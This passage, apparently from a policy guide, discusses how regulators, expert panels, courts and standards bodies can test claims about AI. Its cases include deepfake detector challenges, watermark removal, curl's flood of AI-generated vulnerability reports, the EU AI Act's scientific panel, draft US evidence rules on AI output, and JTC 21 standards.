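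NIST asked its main advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), to find out what had gone wrong. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* reports that, according to the experts, NIST had too little expertise of its own in some areas and trusted the NSA too much. NIST had heard concerns as early as 2006. The law directed NIST to consult the NSA, so NIST needed people who could tell when the NSA's advice was bad.

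The reforms concentrated on openness. NIST published a draft of its procedures for developing cryptographic standards and invited comments. VCAT's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) recommended, among other things, that NIST work openly with cryptographers on the experts' technical proposals. By that October, NIST had also begun an internal review of its cryptographic publications and joined a research forum linked to the body that develops internet standards (NIST, 2014).

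Those changes make it harder to overlook a warning, but a body that runs an adversarial review should also promise to answer every serious attack in writing before it approves the claim. It should also put the burden of explanation on the submitter. NIST could have asked the NSA to show that it had generated *P* and *Q* by a method that left nobody knowing *d*. If the NSA had refused, NIST could have rejected the design without proving that a back door existed.

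### Challenges for deepfake detectors

In 2019 and 2020, Facebook ran a public Deepfake Detection Challenge (separate from the later British one) with $1 million in prizes. More than 2,000 entrants trained detectors on a large set of videos Facebook had commissioned, and a public leaderboard showed how their entries did on a test set. Facebook then ran the detectors on 10,000 clips that no entrant had seen.

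The best accuracy was about 83% on the leaderboard but 65% on the hidden clips. If half of those clips were fake, guessing would have scored 50%. The eventual winner had ranked fourth on the leaderboard, and the runner-up 37th. Entrants could keep adjusting a detector until its leaderboard score improved, so some had probably fitted theirs to that particular test. The hidden clips also included types of material that were missing from the training videos. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* later found a similar drop on fakes from social media.

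A regulator who receives a leaderboard score should therefore ask for the result on data that stayed hidden until the end. Even that result is only partly adversarial, because Facebook rewarded people for building detectors but not for making fakes that fooled the best ones. A second round could reward people for fooling the finalists' detectors, which would be closer to what a detector faces once forgers know which product a platform uses.

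### Whether watermarks survive

Many AI companies put an invisible watermark in the images their models produce, a faint pattern that software can detect later. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content by methods that are robust "as far as this is technically feasible". A vendor can truthfully say that its watermark survives ordinary edits such as cropping and compression. Whether it survives deliberate attempts to remove it is a separate question, and the evidence that it does is much weaker.

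A challenge at NeurIPS 2024, a large AI conference, invited teams to remove invisible watermarks from images while preserving image quality. Teams knew little about the watermarks in one track and more in the other. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) reported removing 95.7% of the watermarks with negligible loss of quality. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) tested an attack on several published watermarking schemes, including some that alter an image's structure and were supposed to be especially hard to remove. The attack reduced the best detection rate among these structural schemes to 43%.

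The quality condition is a good example of defining a break properly, because anyone can destroy a watermark by destroying the picture. Despite these test results, watermarks could still identify a lot of ordinary AI material, since most people who share an AI image won't attack the mark. Newer marks may also be stronger. But a rule that treats unmarked images as genuine would help people who remove the mark to pass off AI images as real.

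Forgery may be the more serious problem for a regulator. Müller and colleagues showed in 2025 that attackers could add certain watermarks to images the watermarked model had not generated. This could make a genuine photograph look AI-generated. A challenge that rewards only watermark removal would miss forgery, so the organiser should offer a prize for each.

### How much it means to survive

Suppose that, before the challenge, there is a probability *f* that a claim has a serious flaw, and that each of *n* skilled teams has an independent chance *q* of finding it. If nobody does, the probability that the flaw exists is

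*f*(1 − *q*)^*n* / (*f*(1 − *q*)^*n* + 1 − *f*)

With *f* at 50% and *q* at 10%, the probability falls only to about 45% if two teams try to break the claim and fail. If 30 teams fail, it falls to about 4%. The organiser should therefore report how many people made a serious attempt and how long they spent, because far more people may have registered than seriously tried.

Even 30 teams may be less reassuring than the formula suggests, because teams that use the same methods will miss the same flaws. David Jao, a co-inventor of SIKE, called the mathematics behind the successful attack "really unexpected". *q* may have been close to zero for the usual specialists, however many of them tried. Inviting people from neighbouring fields could do more to expose flaws than doubling the prize.

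The history of curl shows how long a flaw can survive scrutiny. curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. In *The pressure*, written in the first half of 2026, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, noted that Anthropic's Mythos had found a single low-severity problem in its first scan of the code, and that the last high-severity flaw dated from October 2023. He also warned that security problems remained. In October 2026 he announced another high-severity flaw and, in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026), scheduled an early release to fix it along with 21 less severe ones. A submitter who had cited the Mythos scan as proof of safety would have reported its result accurately, but that result was very weak evidence that curl was safe.

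Past attacks on an AI system can also lose much of their value as evidence, because a company can update the model or its filters at any time. A published cipher stays the same, so every failed attack over a decade counts in its favour. The body can keep every attack and rerun the collection on each new version to check whether old flaws have returned. But the developer may have trained the new version on those attacks, so the body should keep some secret and add new ones.

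### Worthless reports and the curl project

From 2019, curl paid people who found security flaws in its software. The programme confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000, a little more than $1,000 per vulnerability, which is cheap for software so many devices depend on. For years, more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, largely because people submitted chatbot text without checking it.

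Some of these reports were entirely invented. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of talk slides, dissects one that described a fault in a function that did not exist, a crash that did not happen and made-up output from a debugging tool. A demonstration pasted into a report is therefore not evidence until someone else runs it.

curl tried milder remedies before it gave up on rewards. According to LWN, it required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. Stenberg also considered charging a fee, but thought it would be hard to administer internationally and would deter some people with real findings. The rewards ended on 31 January 2026.

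The invented reports have since almost disappeared, though ending the rewards may not be the main reason. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that they had been practically gone since the spring, and that all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent. The number of reports rose after the rewards ended, so people evidently had other reasons to send them. Better models probably explain much of the improvement in quality.

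Accurate reports were harder to handle. The curl project stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July, and during part of October it received about 10 a day. Since 26 October it has asked people to submit anything below high severity in public, where others can help assess it. Stenberg (2026) accepts in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives criminals slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the project also asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words, and it promises to publish every report, valid or not.

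A public body that invites attacks on an AI claim should require a demonstration that its own staff can run from a clean start. That rule would have stopped the invented reports, and AI has made it much easier for honest reporters to follow. But a working demonstration doesn't show whether the failure matters. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a program to reproduce it. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers judged 5 to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, 3 not to be bugs, and 1 to be completely wrong, because its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains why so few qualified. Still, most of the 45 had shown real faults that were unlikely to harm anyone, so reporters should also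 have to state which part of the claim their demonstration breaks.

Sustained cooperation may produce better results than an open call. Engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools on curl's code for about a year and worked closely with the maintainers. Stenberg credits them with 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or individual had found (*A curl audit by Aisle*, 2026). A body with a small staff could run an open call to find people who are good at breaking the system, then pay the best few to continue.

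A chatbot can answer the same request differently each time, so a reproducible demonstration has to allow for chance. The reporter should give the model version, the settings and how often the attack works, and staff can then try it 20 times. Some people with real evidence, such as a teacher whose detector keeps flagging honest pupils, won't be able to build a demonstration. Staff should record their reports as leads to test, not as breaks. They also need to budget for the work before opening the call, because 10 reports a day, at two hours each, would take up two or three people full-time.

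## Choosing and running an expert panel

After the tests and attacks, a panel of experts can help staff with any remaining disagreements about what the results mean. Its members can judge whether a study of one model or group of people applies to another, and explain why two studies conflict. For example, the trial by Hong and colleagues gave novices AI models from 2025, and a panel could tell a regulator how well its results predict what a trained biologist could do with a model from 2026.

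A panel can't supply a measurement that nobody has made. If the European Commission asked ten experts how often Thorn's classifier would wrongly flag ordinary Europeans' photographs, their answers would be guesses, and so would the average. Readers could easily mistake that average for a finding if an official report printed it under the panel's name. Members should therefore be free to answer that nobody has tested this, and to describe the test they would want.

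### Selecting members and writing the questions

Staff should write the questions before they choose the members, because the questions determine what knowledge the panel needs. "Is this AI-writing detector good enough for schools?" is a poor question because the answer is partly a policy judgement. A better question for experts is "What share of essays by second-language writers would the detector flag at the recommended threshold?" Officials can then decide what share is acceptable.

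Each question needs at least two panel members who know the subject, so that someone can challenge each expert's claims. A panel on essay detectors might include someone who builds them, someone who has tried to evade them, a statistician and a teacher who has handled accusations. Reputation is a poor guide to accuracy. Burgman and colleagues reported in 2011 that experts' qualifications, experience and standing among their peers did little to predict how well they answered factual questions in their own fields.

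Members should declare their employers, clients, grants and shares, and any unpaid ties, such as free access to a company's models. Many people with practical knowledge of the leading models have worked for an AI company, taken its money or depended on it for access. Excluding all of them would leave a panel that knew little about how the tests are done. A workable compromise is to let people with a stake in the answer give evidence and answer questions, but not vote.

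To balance a panel, it is more useful to cover the relevant disciplines and include at least one informed person who doubts the claim than to seat equal numbers on each side. If nearly all the studies agree, an evenly split panel would misrepresent them.

The panel's report should record how members voted and let dissenters explain their reasons in their own words. Otherwise, a report can seem to have the support of people who rejected its findings. This happened when Australia's age-check trial still listed John Pane as an adviser after he had resigned.

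### Collecting numerical estimates

Sometimes officials need a number before anyone can run a test. Asking experts for it in an open meeting works badly, because people drift towards the view of whoever speaks first or is most senior. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is one way to avoid this. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and how confident they are that the range contains the true value. A facilitator shows everyone the answers without names, and the group discusses the reasons for the differences. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages those.

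Suppose five experts estimate the share of a school's honest essays that a detector would wrongly flag as AI-written. In the discussion, the expert with the highest estimate explains that many pupils write in a second language, which the others had overlooked. Another points out that the vendor has raised the detector's threshold, which the first expert hadn't known. A later test shows that the true rate is 6%.

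| | First estimates | Second estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 1%, 2%, 2%, 4%, 16% | 2%, 3%, 4%, 5%, 11% |
| Mean | 5% | 5% |
| Average squared error of the individuals | 32.2 | 11 |
| Average squared distance from the mean | 31.2 | 10 |
| Squared error of the mean | 1 | 1 |

The last three rows follow a rule that holds for any set of estimates. If *m* is the mean of the estimates *x*ᵢ and *t* is the true value, then

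(*m* − *t*)² = average of (*x*ᵢ − *t*)² − average of (*x*ᵢ − *m*)²

The mean is therefore never worse than the typical individual by this measure, and it is much better when people err in different directions. In the example, the discussion made the individuals more accurate but did not change the mean. The discussion would still have been useful, because staff learned from it which pupils to include in a test.

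In a study published in 2018, Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol by asking 76 people in eight groups to estimate 14 future facts about the Great Barrier Reef. The group averages were almost always more accurate than the individual estimates, and discussion improved the estimates further. This is good evidence for the method, though it may apply less well to AI models, which change faster than reefs.

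Averaging can't correct a mistake that everybody makes. If the true rate in the example had been 20%, all five experts would have been too low, and the mean would have been wrong by 15 percentage points. Something similar happened in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, where participants made estimates, debated them and revised them. The subject experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with excellent records gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. One surprise doesn't discredit probabilistic forecasting, but the participants also underestimated AI's progress on several other tests. Staff who use such estimates for AI should date them and collect new ones often.

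### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act provides for a panel of independent scientists to advise the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. They serve renewable two-year terms, and the Commission says most of them are academics. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

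The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. The Commission had to hold an open call and seek one to three members from each EU country, and from each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if suitable people applied. At least four-fifths of the members must come from those countries, and 49 of the 60 do. The national limits help give the panel legitimacy across Europe, but they could exclude the most knowledgeable applicant if that person's country already has three members. The Commission may waive the limits if they would leave gaps in expertise.

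Members can do three things that an ordinary advisory committee often can't.

| Action | Who has to support it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a public-interest hearing with companies or other outsiders | Three members | The chair may ask the secretariat to organise it, and the participants and conclusions become public |
| Seek documents or information from a model's provider | One-third of members, or 20 | The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate |
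| Send a "qualified alert" | More than half of members, or 31 | The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to investigate or take other measures |

A qualified alert is a formal warning that a general-purpose model may pose a concrete risk across the EU, or may meet the Act's conditions for stricter regulation. The process can take longer than the two-week limit suggests, because the two weeks start only when the AI Office has a complete alert. The Office can ask for more information at any point before it decides, and the alert is then incomplete until the Office receives an answer.

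The majority rule protects companies from an alert that only a few members believe in. But the regulation lets only the rapporteur, who leads the task, and up to two contributors see documents obtained from a company. At least 28 of the 31 members needed for an alert might therefore have to vote on evidence they hadn't seen. Those three could write a summary without trade secrets, and the other members would be wise to insist on one.

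Panel members may prepare alerts on their own initiative, but the Commission pays only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so these alerts depend on busy people working unpaid. The Office also helps run the panel's secretariat and decides what to do with the panel's requests. The panel is therefore less independent of the Office than it is of AI companies.

### How the panel handles ties to AI companies

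During their terms, members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one, if doing so could affect their independence. The rule applies to individuals and doesn't clearly exclude someone whose employer has an agreement with a provider. This matters because the panel includes people from organisations that test companies' models. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR, and both organisations are among the evaluators that now work inside OpenAI.

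The Commission deals with such ties mainly by disclosure. It publishes members' biographies and declarations of interest, which must cover anything that people might reasonably see as compromising, including relevant interests of close family. The secretariat manages conflicts, and the Commission has to consider them when it assigns tasks. For a task concerning an OpenAI model, for example, the Commission could choose a rapporteur with no link to Apollo or METR. The regulation doesn't specify when a member with a declared interest must abstain from a vote on an alert.

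It is reasonable to appoint people who have tested the leading models, because they are among those best placed to recognise a dangerous result. METR has said that it takes no payment from companies for its evaluations, although it receives free access to models. An organisation that depends on access might still hesitate to annoy the company that grants it. It would be useful for panel members to declare which company grants the access, what the access includes and whether the company can end it.

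Members must update their declarations when their circumstances change. The Commission last updated its panel page on 5 November 2026, shortly before OpenAI announced its agreements with the evaluators. Anyone assessing a later opinion on an OpenAI model should check for newer declarations. The rule also allows former employees of AI companies, such as Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024. Their declarations should state whether they still hold shares.

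On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI that improves itself. When the European Commission published these subjects, it included no conclusions and mentioned no qualified alert, but the panel may still have sent one. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for business secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but doesn't list alerts separately. The Commission could remove the doubt by publishing the number of alerts each year and how it responded.

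### AI output as evidence in American courts

The US Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules helps write the rules on what evidence federal courts may admit. Its nine members are judges, lawyers in private practice, a public defender and a representative of the Department of Justice. They understand trials well, but they have needed outsiders to explain AI. A rule they propose needs approval from a parent committee, the federal courts' governing body and the Supreme Court, and Congress can block it.

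Since 2023 the committee has studied a gap in the rules. Rule 702 requires a party that calls an expert to show that the expert's methods are reliable, but it is unclear whether the rule would apply if a party offered an AI system's output through someone who merely "pressed the button". For example, if software copies the contents of a suspect's phone, the copy may not need an expert. But if another program analyses the messages and identifies the suspect's most important contact, it is doing an analyst's work, and the other side can't cross-examine it.

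In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for comment. The rule would have applied Rule 702's tests to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The committee voted 8–1, according to CDO Magazine's *US Judicial Committee Seeks Public Input on AI-Generated Evidence* (2025), which cited Reuters. It wanted comments partly to find out whether any rule was needed, and didn't regard publication as a commitment.

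The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings on its draft rule on AI-created evidence in January 2026. The five witnesses at the first were mostly sceptical, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026). The second, on 29 January, filled 110 pages of the committee's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2026). A committee agenda book (2026) mentions more than 70 written comments, while the minutes of the committee's May meeting record 59 by the deadline. The larger number may include late comments, or the 15 on another rule published at the same time. Of the 59, 3 supported the draft as it stood, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it.

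The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule because AI output often does the same job as expert testimony. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market group, shared the aim but argued that the text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Explaining how to admit AI output without an expert may lead more people to try it.

Commenters also disagreed about whether the problem existed yet. In written testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness searched the case law and reported finding no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee in May that defenders were already seeing AI-generated evidence without an expert in their cases. Both may be right, because a search of case law finds only disputes that led to a ruling and would miss a defendant who pleaded guilty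 after seeing the software's output. The first witness was also writing only about generative AI, and the rule covers more than that. The committee could have asked defenders' offices and prosecutors to count such evidence over six months.

### The May 2026 redraft

The May report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) contains a much-changed Rule 707. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence, drops the exception for simple instruments and requires the party offering the evidence to give notice. That party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies with a low error rate.

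This is a good compromise between commenters who wanted an expert every time and those who thought strong tests could be enough. An expert who can describe a program's design may know little about how often it is wrong, which a large independent test could show without explaining the design. However, the exception depends heavily on the quality of the test.

The committee's draft explanatory note suggests what a judge should look for:

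- whether the training data represent the people involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it
- whether the opposing party has had enough information and access to challenge it.

A regulator could ask a submitter for the same things. The note also advises judges to reject most output that nobody can explain, unless a party has an expert show how the system was trained and that it rarely makes mistakes.

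The definition of AI in draft Rule 707 could include a lot of ordinary software. It comes from a 2020 statute and covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. The Department of Justice objected that many established forensic tools combine AI with other technology, and said it would prefer not to have the rule. The draft would exempt facts that courts already accept without proof, such as distances from Google Maps, but the department thought judges would apply that exemption inconsistently.

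The redraft would need a new round of public comment. The committee decided unanimously to discuss it first with technical experts and practising lawyers that autumn.

### Deepfakes and draft Rule 901(c)

Under the existing Rule 901, the party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. A witness who recognises the people in a video is usually enough. The committee has drafted a stricter test for disputed items, Rule 901(c), but has not approved it. Under the draft, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item must first present evidence from which a reasonable person could agree. The party offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. If the judge admits it, the challenger can still tell the jury that it is fake.

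Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's rules, told members that Rule 901(c) would change the results of two court decisions. In one, a New York appeals court excluded a video as a possible deepfake that had not been sufficiently authenticated, and a dissenting judge complained that the majority had reversed the usual burden of proof. In the other, a federal court in Virginia accepted a witness's testimony as enough to authenticate a video despite a credible challenge.

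Elizabeth Shapiro, representing the Department of Justice, asked how anyone could complete the first step if good deepfakes are undetectable. Capra answered that there could be other signs, such as where a file came from. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists eight signs that Capra has since proposed adding to the explanatory note, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, the absence of the original file, and gaps in the record of who held it. Most of these signs concern a file's history, so a detector's result on the picture or sound would be only part of the evidence.

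The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, suggested that the first step might instead be too easy, because a defendant could just swear that he was not the person in the video. How often courts use the rule could depend largely on whether a sworn denial is enough. If it is, prosecutors may need experts for many ordinary recordings, but if courts require more, an innocent person without access to the original file may have no way to start a challenge.

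The committee also debated whether judges would do better than juries. Capra argued that judges would gain experience of deepfakes, while Shapiro doubted that this would help if the fakes are so hard to detect. According to the minutes, neither cited an experiment. More discussion is unlikely to settle the question, but it wouldn't be hard to run an experiment that gives judges and mock jurors the same mixture of real and fake recordings, along with the kind of supporting facts on Capra's list.

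### What the survey of judges found

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed federal trial judges about deepfakes. Of the 931 who replied, 15 (1.6%) reported that someone had challenged evidence as a deepfake, and most of the 15 had seen this only once. Among judges without such a case, 82% said they would require some initial evidence before considering a challenge, as the draft rule would. A narrow majority of them also wanted the rules amended.

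The survey suggests that such disputes were rare in federal courts. But only 45% of judges replied, and they could report only the fakes that someone had challenged. The disputes may be more common in state courts. Brinsa quotes a Virginia state judge who told Law.com that family cases were a hotbed for fabricated images.

One survey answer led the committee to a case in Texas. An informant had given the government fabricated audiovisual material, which led to another person's indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the case against that person, and a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa notes that nobody has established whether generative AI made the material. The case shows that a fabrication can do serious harm before any judge rules on it, but it is weak support for Rule 901(c) because, apart from the rules on privilege, the Federal Rules of Evidence don't apply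 to grand juries, which issue federal indictments.

### What OpenAI and Meta told the committee

The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026 for the expert conference it had planned in May. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from LCJ, a group of lawyers who mostly defend companies, describes the conference's purpose as evaluating whether the two draft rules were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable.

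Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee that AI images keep improving and that she did not believe there would be a scientific way to detect them in future. She added that there is no universal way to check an item because companies use different watermarks. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said that people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic material, and that producing such output now takes little time or money. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) has OpenAI's warning in its headline and mentions the 15 judges below it.

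Experiments can test Norder's statement. Anderson's is a prediction about every future method, which no current test could confirm. Detectors perform worse on new kinds of fakes but still catch many, so her prediction doesn't mean that detection is useless today. Both speakers have worked on systems for labelling AI content, so they know where those systems fail, but their employers could benefit if courts came to rely on such labels.

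The panel also included other experts, such as Hany Farid, who helped develop PhotoDNA, and James Horan of NIST, but news coverage focused on the two companies. Engineers and product managers could tell the committee how easy it is to make a deepfake, but they had little basis for saying how often one reaches a courtroom. The committee had planned to hear from trial lawyers about that.

### The case for waiting and its costs

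Those who want to wait argue that courts have long dealt with forged documents and edited photographs. Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* reports that the committee had earlier given this reason for not adopting a special rule. Presenting fabricated evidence is already a crime. A new rule might encourage defendants to call genuine videos fake, which would delay trials and force prosecutors to hire experts. Members also worried about writing a definition of generative AI that would soon be outdated, and about regulating a problem before they had real cases to learn from.

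Those who want to act respond that deepfakes differ from older forgeries because anyone can make one cheaply, few people can recognise one, and a recording can have an unusually strong effect on a jury. The existing standard was also written when a witness who recognised a voice was probably right. The main drawback of waiting is that the process is slow. Furman noted that even if the committee had published Rule 901(c) in summer 2026, it could not have taken effect until 1 December 2028. On the same timetable, a rule published in 2027 would take effect in December 2029.

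The committee should therefore ask how common these disputes will be in three years. If the share of judges who had seen one doubled every year from 1.6%, it would reach about 13% by then. If it stayed flat, the rule would rarely matter. Nobody knows which is more likely, because the survey has been done only once.

The committee planned to keep a finished draft in reserve so that it could move "without delay" if the problem grew. That would save drafting time, but the rule would still need public comment and all the later approvals. Publishing the draft would have started that process without committing the committee to adopt it. One member objected that the public expects the committee to publish only rules it is ready to propose, but the committee had published Rule 707 the year before without that commitment. The objection has some force, since people may work hard on comments about a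 text that the committee then rewrites, as it did with Rule 707.

Waiting a year was defensible on the evidence the committee had in May. Waiting indefinitely would be harder to defend unless the committee said what would end the wait. It could repeat the survey every year, include state courts, and commit to publishing a rule if the number of credible challenges passed a stated level.

Five days after the Boston meeting, Rule 901(c) was still an unapproved working draft, and by early November neither rule was close to adoption. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project because of concerns about the burden on lawyers, the pace of technology and the definition of AI. PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date* gives the parent committee's next meeting as 5 January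 2027. Ontario has gone further. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and expected to have the text ready in November. If Ontario adopts them, American rule-makers could see whether such rules cause the delays they fear.

### The International AI Safety Report

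Some expert groups review evidence without advising on a particular decision. The best-known example in AI is the group that writes the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated people to an advisory panel. The report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them, but it makes no policy recommendations.

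The report makes no decisions, so it can describe a disagreement without settling it. Nobody has to respond to the report, whereas the EU's AI Office must process a qualified alert. Bengio, who works on the report, also sits on the EU panel.

Staff can use the report to find the main studies on a question and see where specialists disagree. They shouldn't cite it as proof of a submitter's claim, because it mostly assesses existing research and doesn't repeat the tests. They should also check for newer evidence. Its writers issued two shorter updates in late 2025 because a yearly edition was too slow to keep up with the field.

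## Vetting claims inside a standards body

The experts who write a standard can turn a technical claim into a condition that products must meet, whereas an expert panel can only advise. They can question a number at several stages before publication. These stages are broadly the same at ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and at CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies writing the AI Act's standards.

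| Stage | What happens | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A member proposes a standard, and the others decide whether to start work | A test showing that someone can measure what the standard would require |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text | The source of each number |
| Comments | Members object to particular clauses and propose new wording | Results from the objector, and from whoever defends the clause |
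| Resolution | The group accepts, amends or rejects each comment and records the outcome | A reason for each rejection that deals with the results |
| Enquiry and ballot | National standards bodies collect public comments and vote | A trial of the draft test procedure in several laboratories |
| Publication and review | The standard comes out, and members usually review it within five years | A date for retesting products well before that review |

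ISO's comment form has columns for the clause, the objection, the proposed change and the outcome, but none for evidence. A committee could fix this by asking for test results with every comment that disputes or supports a number.

### What consensus means

Standards bodies work by consensus, which ISO/IEC Guide 2 defines as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important part of the interests concerned. CEN and CENELEC use the same definition. A committee must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but it doesn't need unanimity.

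Consensus on a clause that requires 95% accuracy means no important group kept objecting to it. Some members may have tested the figure. Others may have stayed silent because their own product already exceeds it, or because they had no data and assumed somebody else did.

ISO's voting rules also put the burden of evidence on doubters. In the later ballots, a vote against a draft counts only if the member gives technical reasons, but a vote in favour needs none. This stops members from blocking a standard without explanation, but it also lets 30 members who have tested nothing outvote one member with a laboratory report, although the committee still has to try to resolve the objection. Members can best use such a report during drafting, when the group can change a clause without reopening a finished text.

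### A worked comment

Suppose a working group is drafting a standard for detectors of AI-written text, and clause 6.2 reads "Detectors shall achieve 95% accuracy," where "shall" marks a requirement. On a test set with equal numbers of human and AI texts, a detector could comply by catching 90% of the AI texts and never flagging a human one, or by catching every AI text and wrongly flagging 10% of the human ones.

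A useful comment could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clause | 6.2 |
| Type | Technical |
| Comment | The clause names no test data and no type of error. If 5% of the texts are AI-written, a program that never flags anything complies. The group has seen no results showing that any product reaches 95% on realistic text. |
| Proposed change | "An independent laboratory shall test the detector, at the threshold supplied to customers, on at least 2,000 human-written and 1,000 AI-generated texts that the developer has not seen. The texts shall match the uses stated in the product's documentation, and the AI-generated texts shall come from systems on sale in the previous 12 months. The upper 95% confidence limit for the false positive rate shall not exceed 1%, and the lower limit for recall shall be at least 90%. The provider shall publish the number of texts of each kind flagged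 and passed, and the precision at base rates of 1% and 10%. The provider shall repeat the test within 12 months and after any change to the detector." |
| Outcome | Accepted, but the 1% and 90% remain provisional until three laboratories have tried the procedure on the same products |

Under the new wording, a detector would pass if it wrongly flagged no more than 11 of the 2,000 human texts (0.55%) and missed no more than about 80 of the 1,000 AI texts. A product whose true false positive rate was exactly 1% would meet the limit on human texts only about one time in fifty, while one with a rate of 0.3% would nearly always meet it. Vendors may complain that this is stricter than 1%, but they can reduce the difference by paying for a bigger test. With 20,000 human texts, a detector could wrongly flag about 170 (0.85%) and still pass.

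A detector exactly at both limits would have a precision of 91% if one text in ten is AI-written, but only 48% if one in a hundred is. Publishing both figures would help a school see which applies to it.

The new limits are also technical claims, and the commenter has not shown that 1% and 90% are right. The trial in three laboratories would show whether different testers get similar results for the same product, a common check on measurement methods in other fields. If one laboratory found a false positive rate of 0.4% and another found 3%, the procedure would not be ready. If the procedure worked but nobody could justify the limits, the group could require providers to run the test and publish the results, and leave regulators to decide how many errors are acceptable.

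### The European committee on AI standards

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In 2023 the European Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act, and revised the request in 2025. The standards concern high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, and cover subjects including training data, human oversight, accuracy and quality management. The Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so a company needs the standards to work out how to choose and measure one.

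CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025) reports that JTC 21's plenary meeting in May 2025 involved more than 300 experts from 24 countries. More than 1,000 others sit on national "mirror committees", which follow the work and prepare their country's position.

For many harmonised standards, outside consultants advise the European Commission on whether the text meets the law's requirements. The Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that for the AI Act its own staff would do this instead, using the consultants' checklist. Seven officials also follow JTC 21 as observers but don't write the text.

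The checklist has some good criteria for technical claims. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and able to show compliance objectively. "Detectors shall achieve 95% accuracy" would fail on both counts. But a reviewer can apply these criteria just by reading the standard, and none of the criteria the Commission describes requires anyone to run the test. A clause with a reproducible procedure but an unjustified limit could therefore get through.

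Another criterion is that requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. This works better for toys or lifts than for AI quality management, where the Act itself imposes duties on the company.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials used the checklist to review all the drafts. They found problems with the drafts' structure and scope, the level of detail in the technical requirements, and how the standards fitted together. The Commission also assessed ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and ruled that following it would not satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system. One reason was that "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act. A vendor who offers even a genuine ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof of compliance with that requirement is therefore claiming too much.

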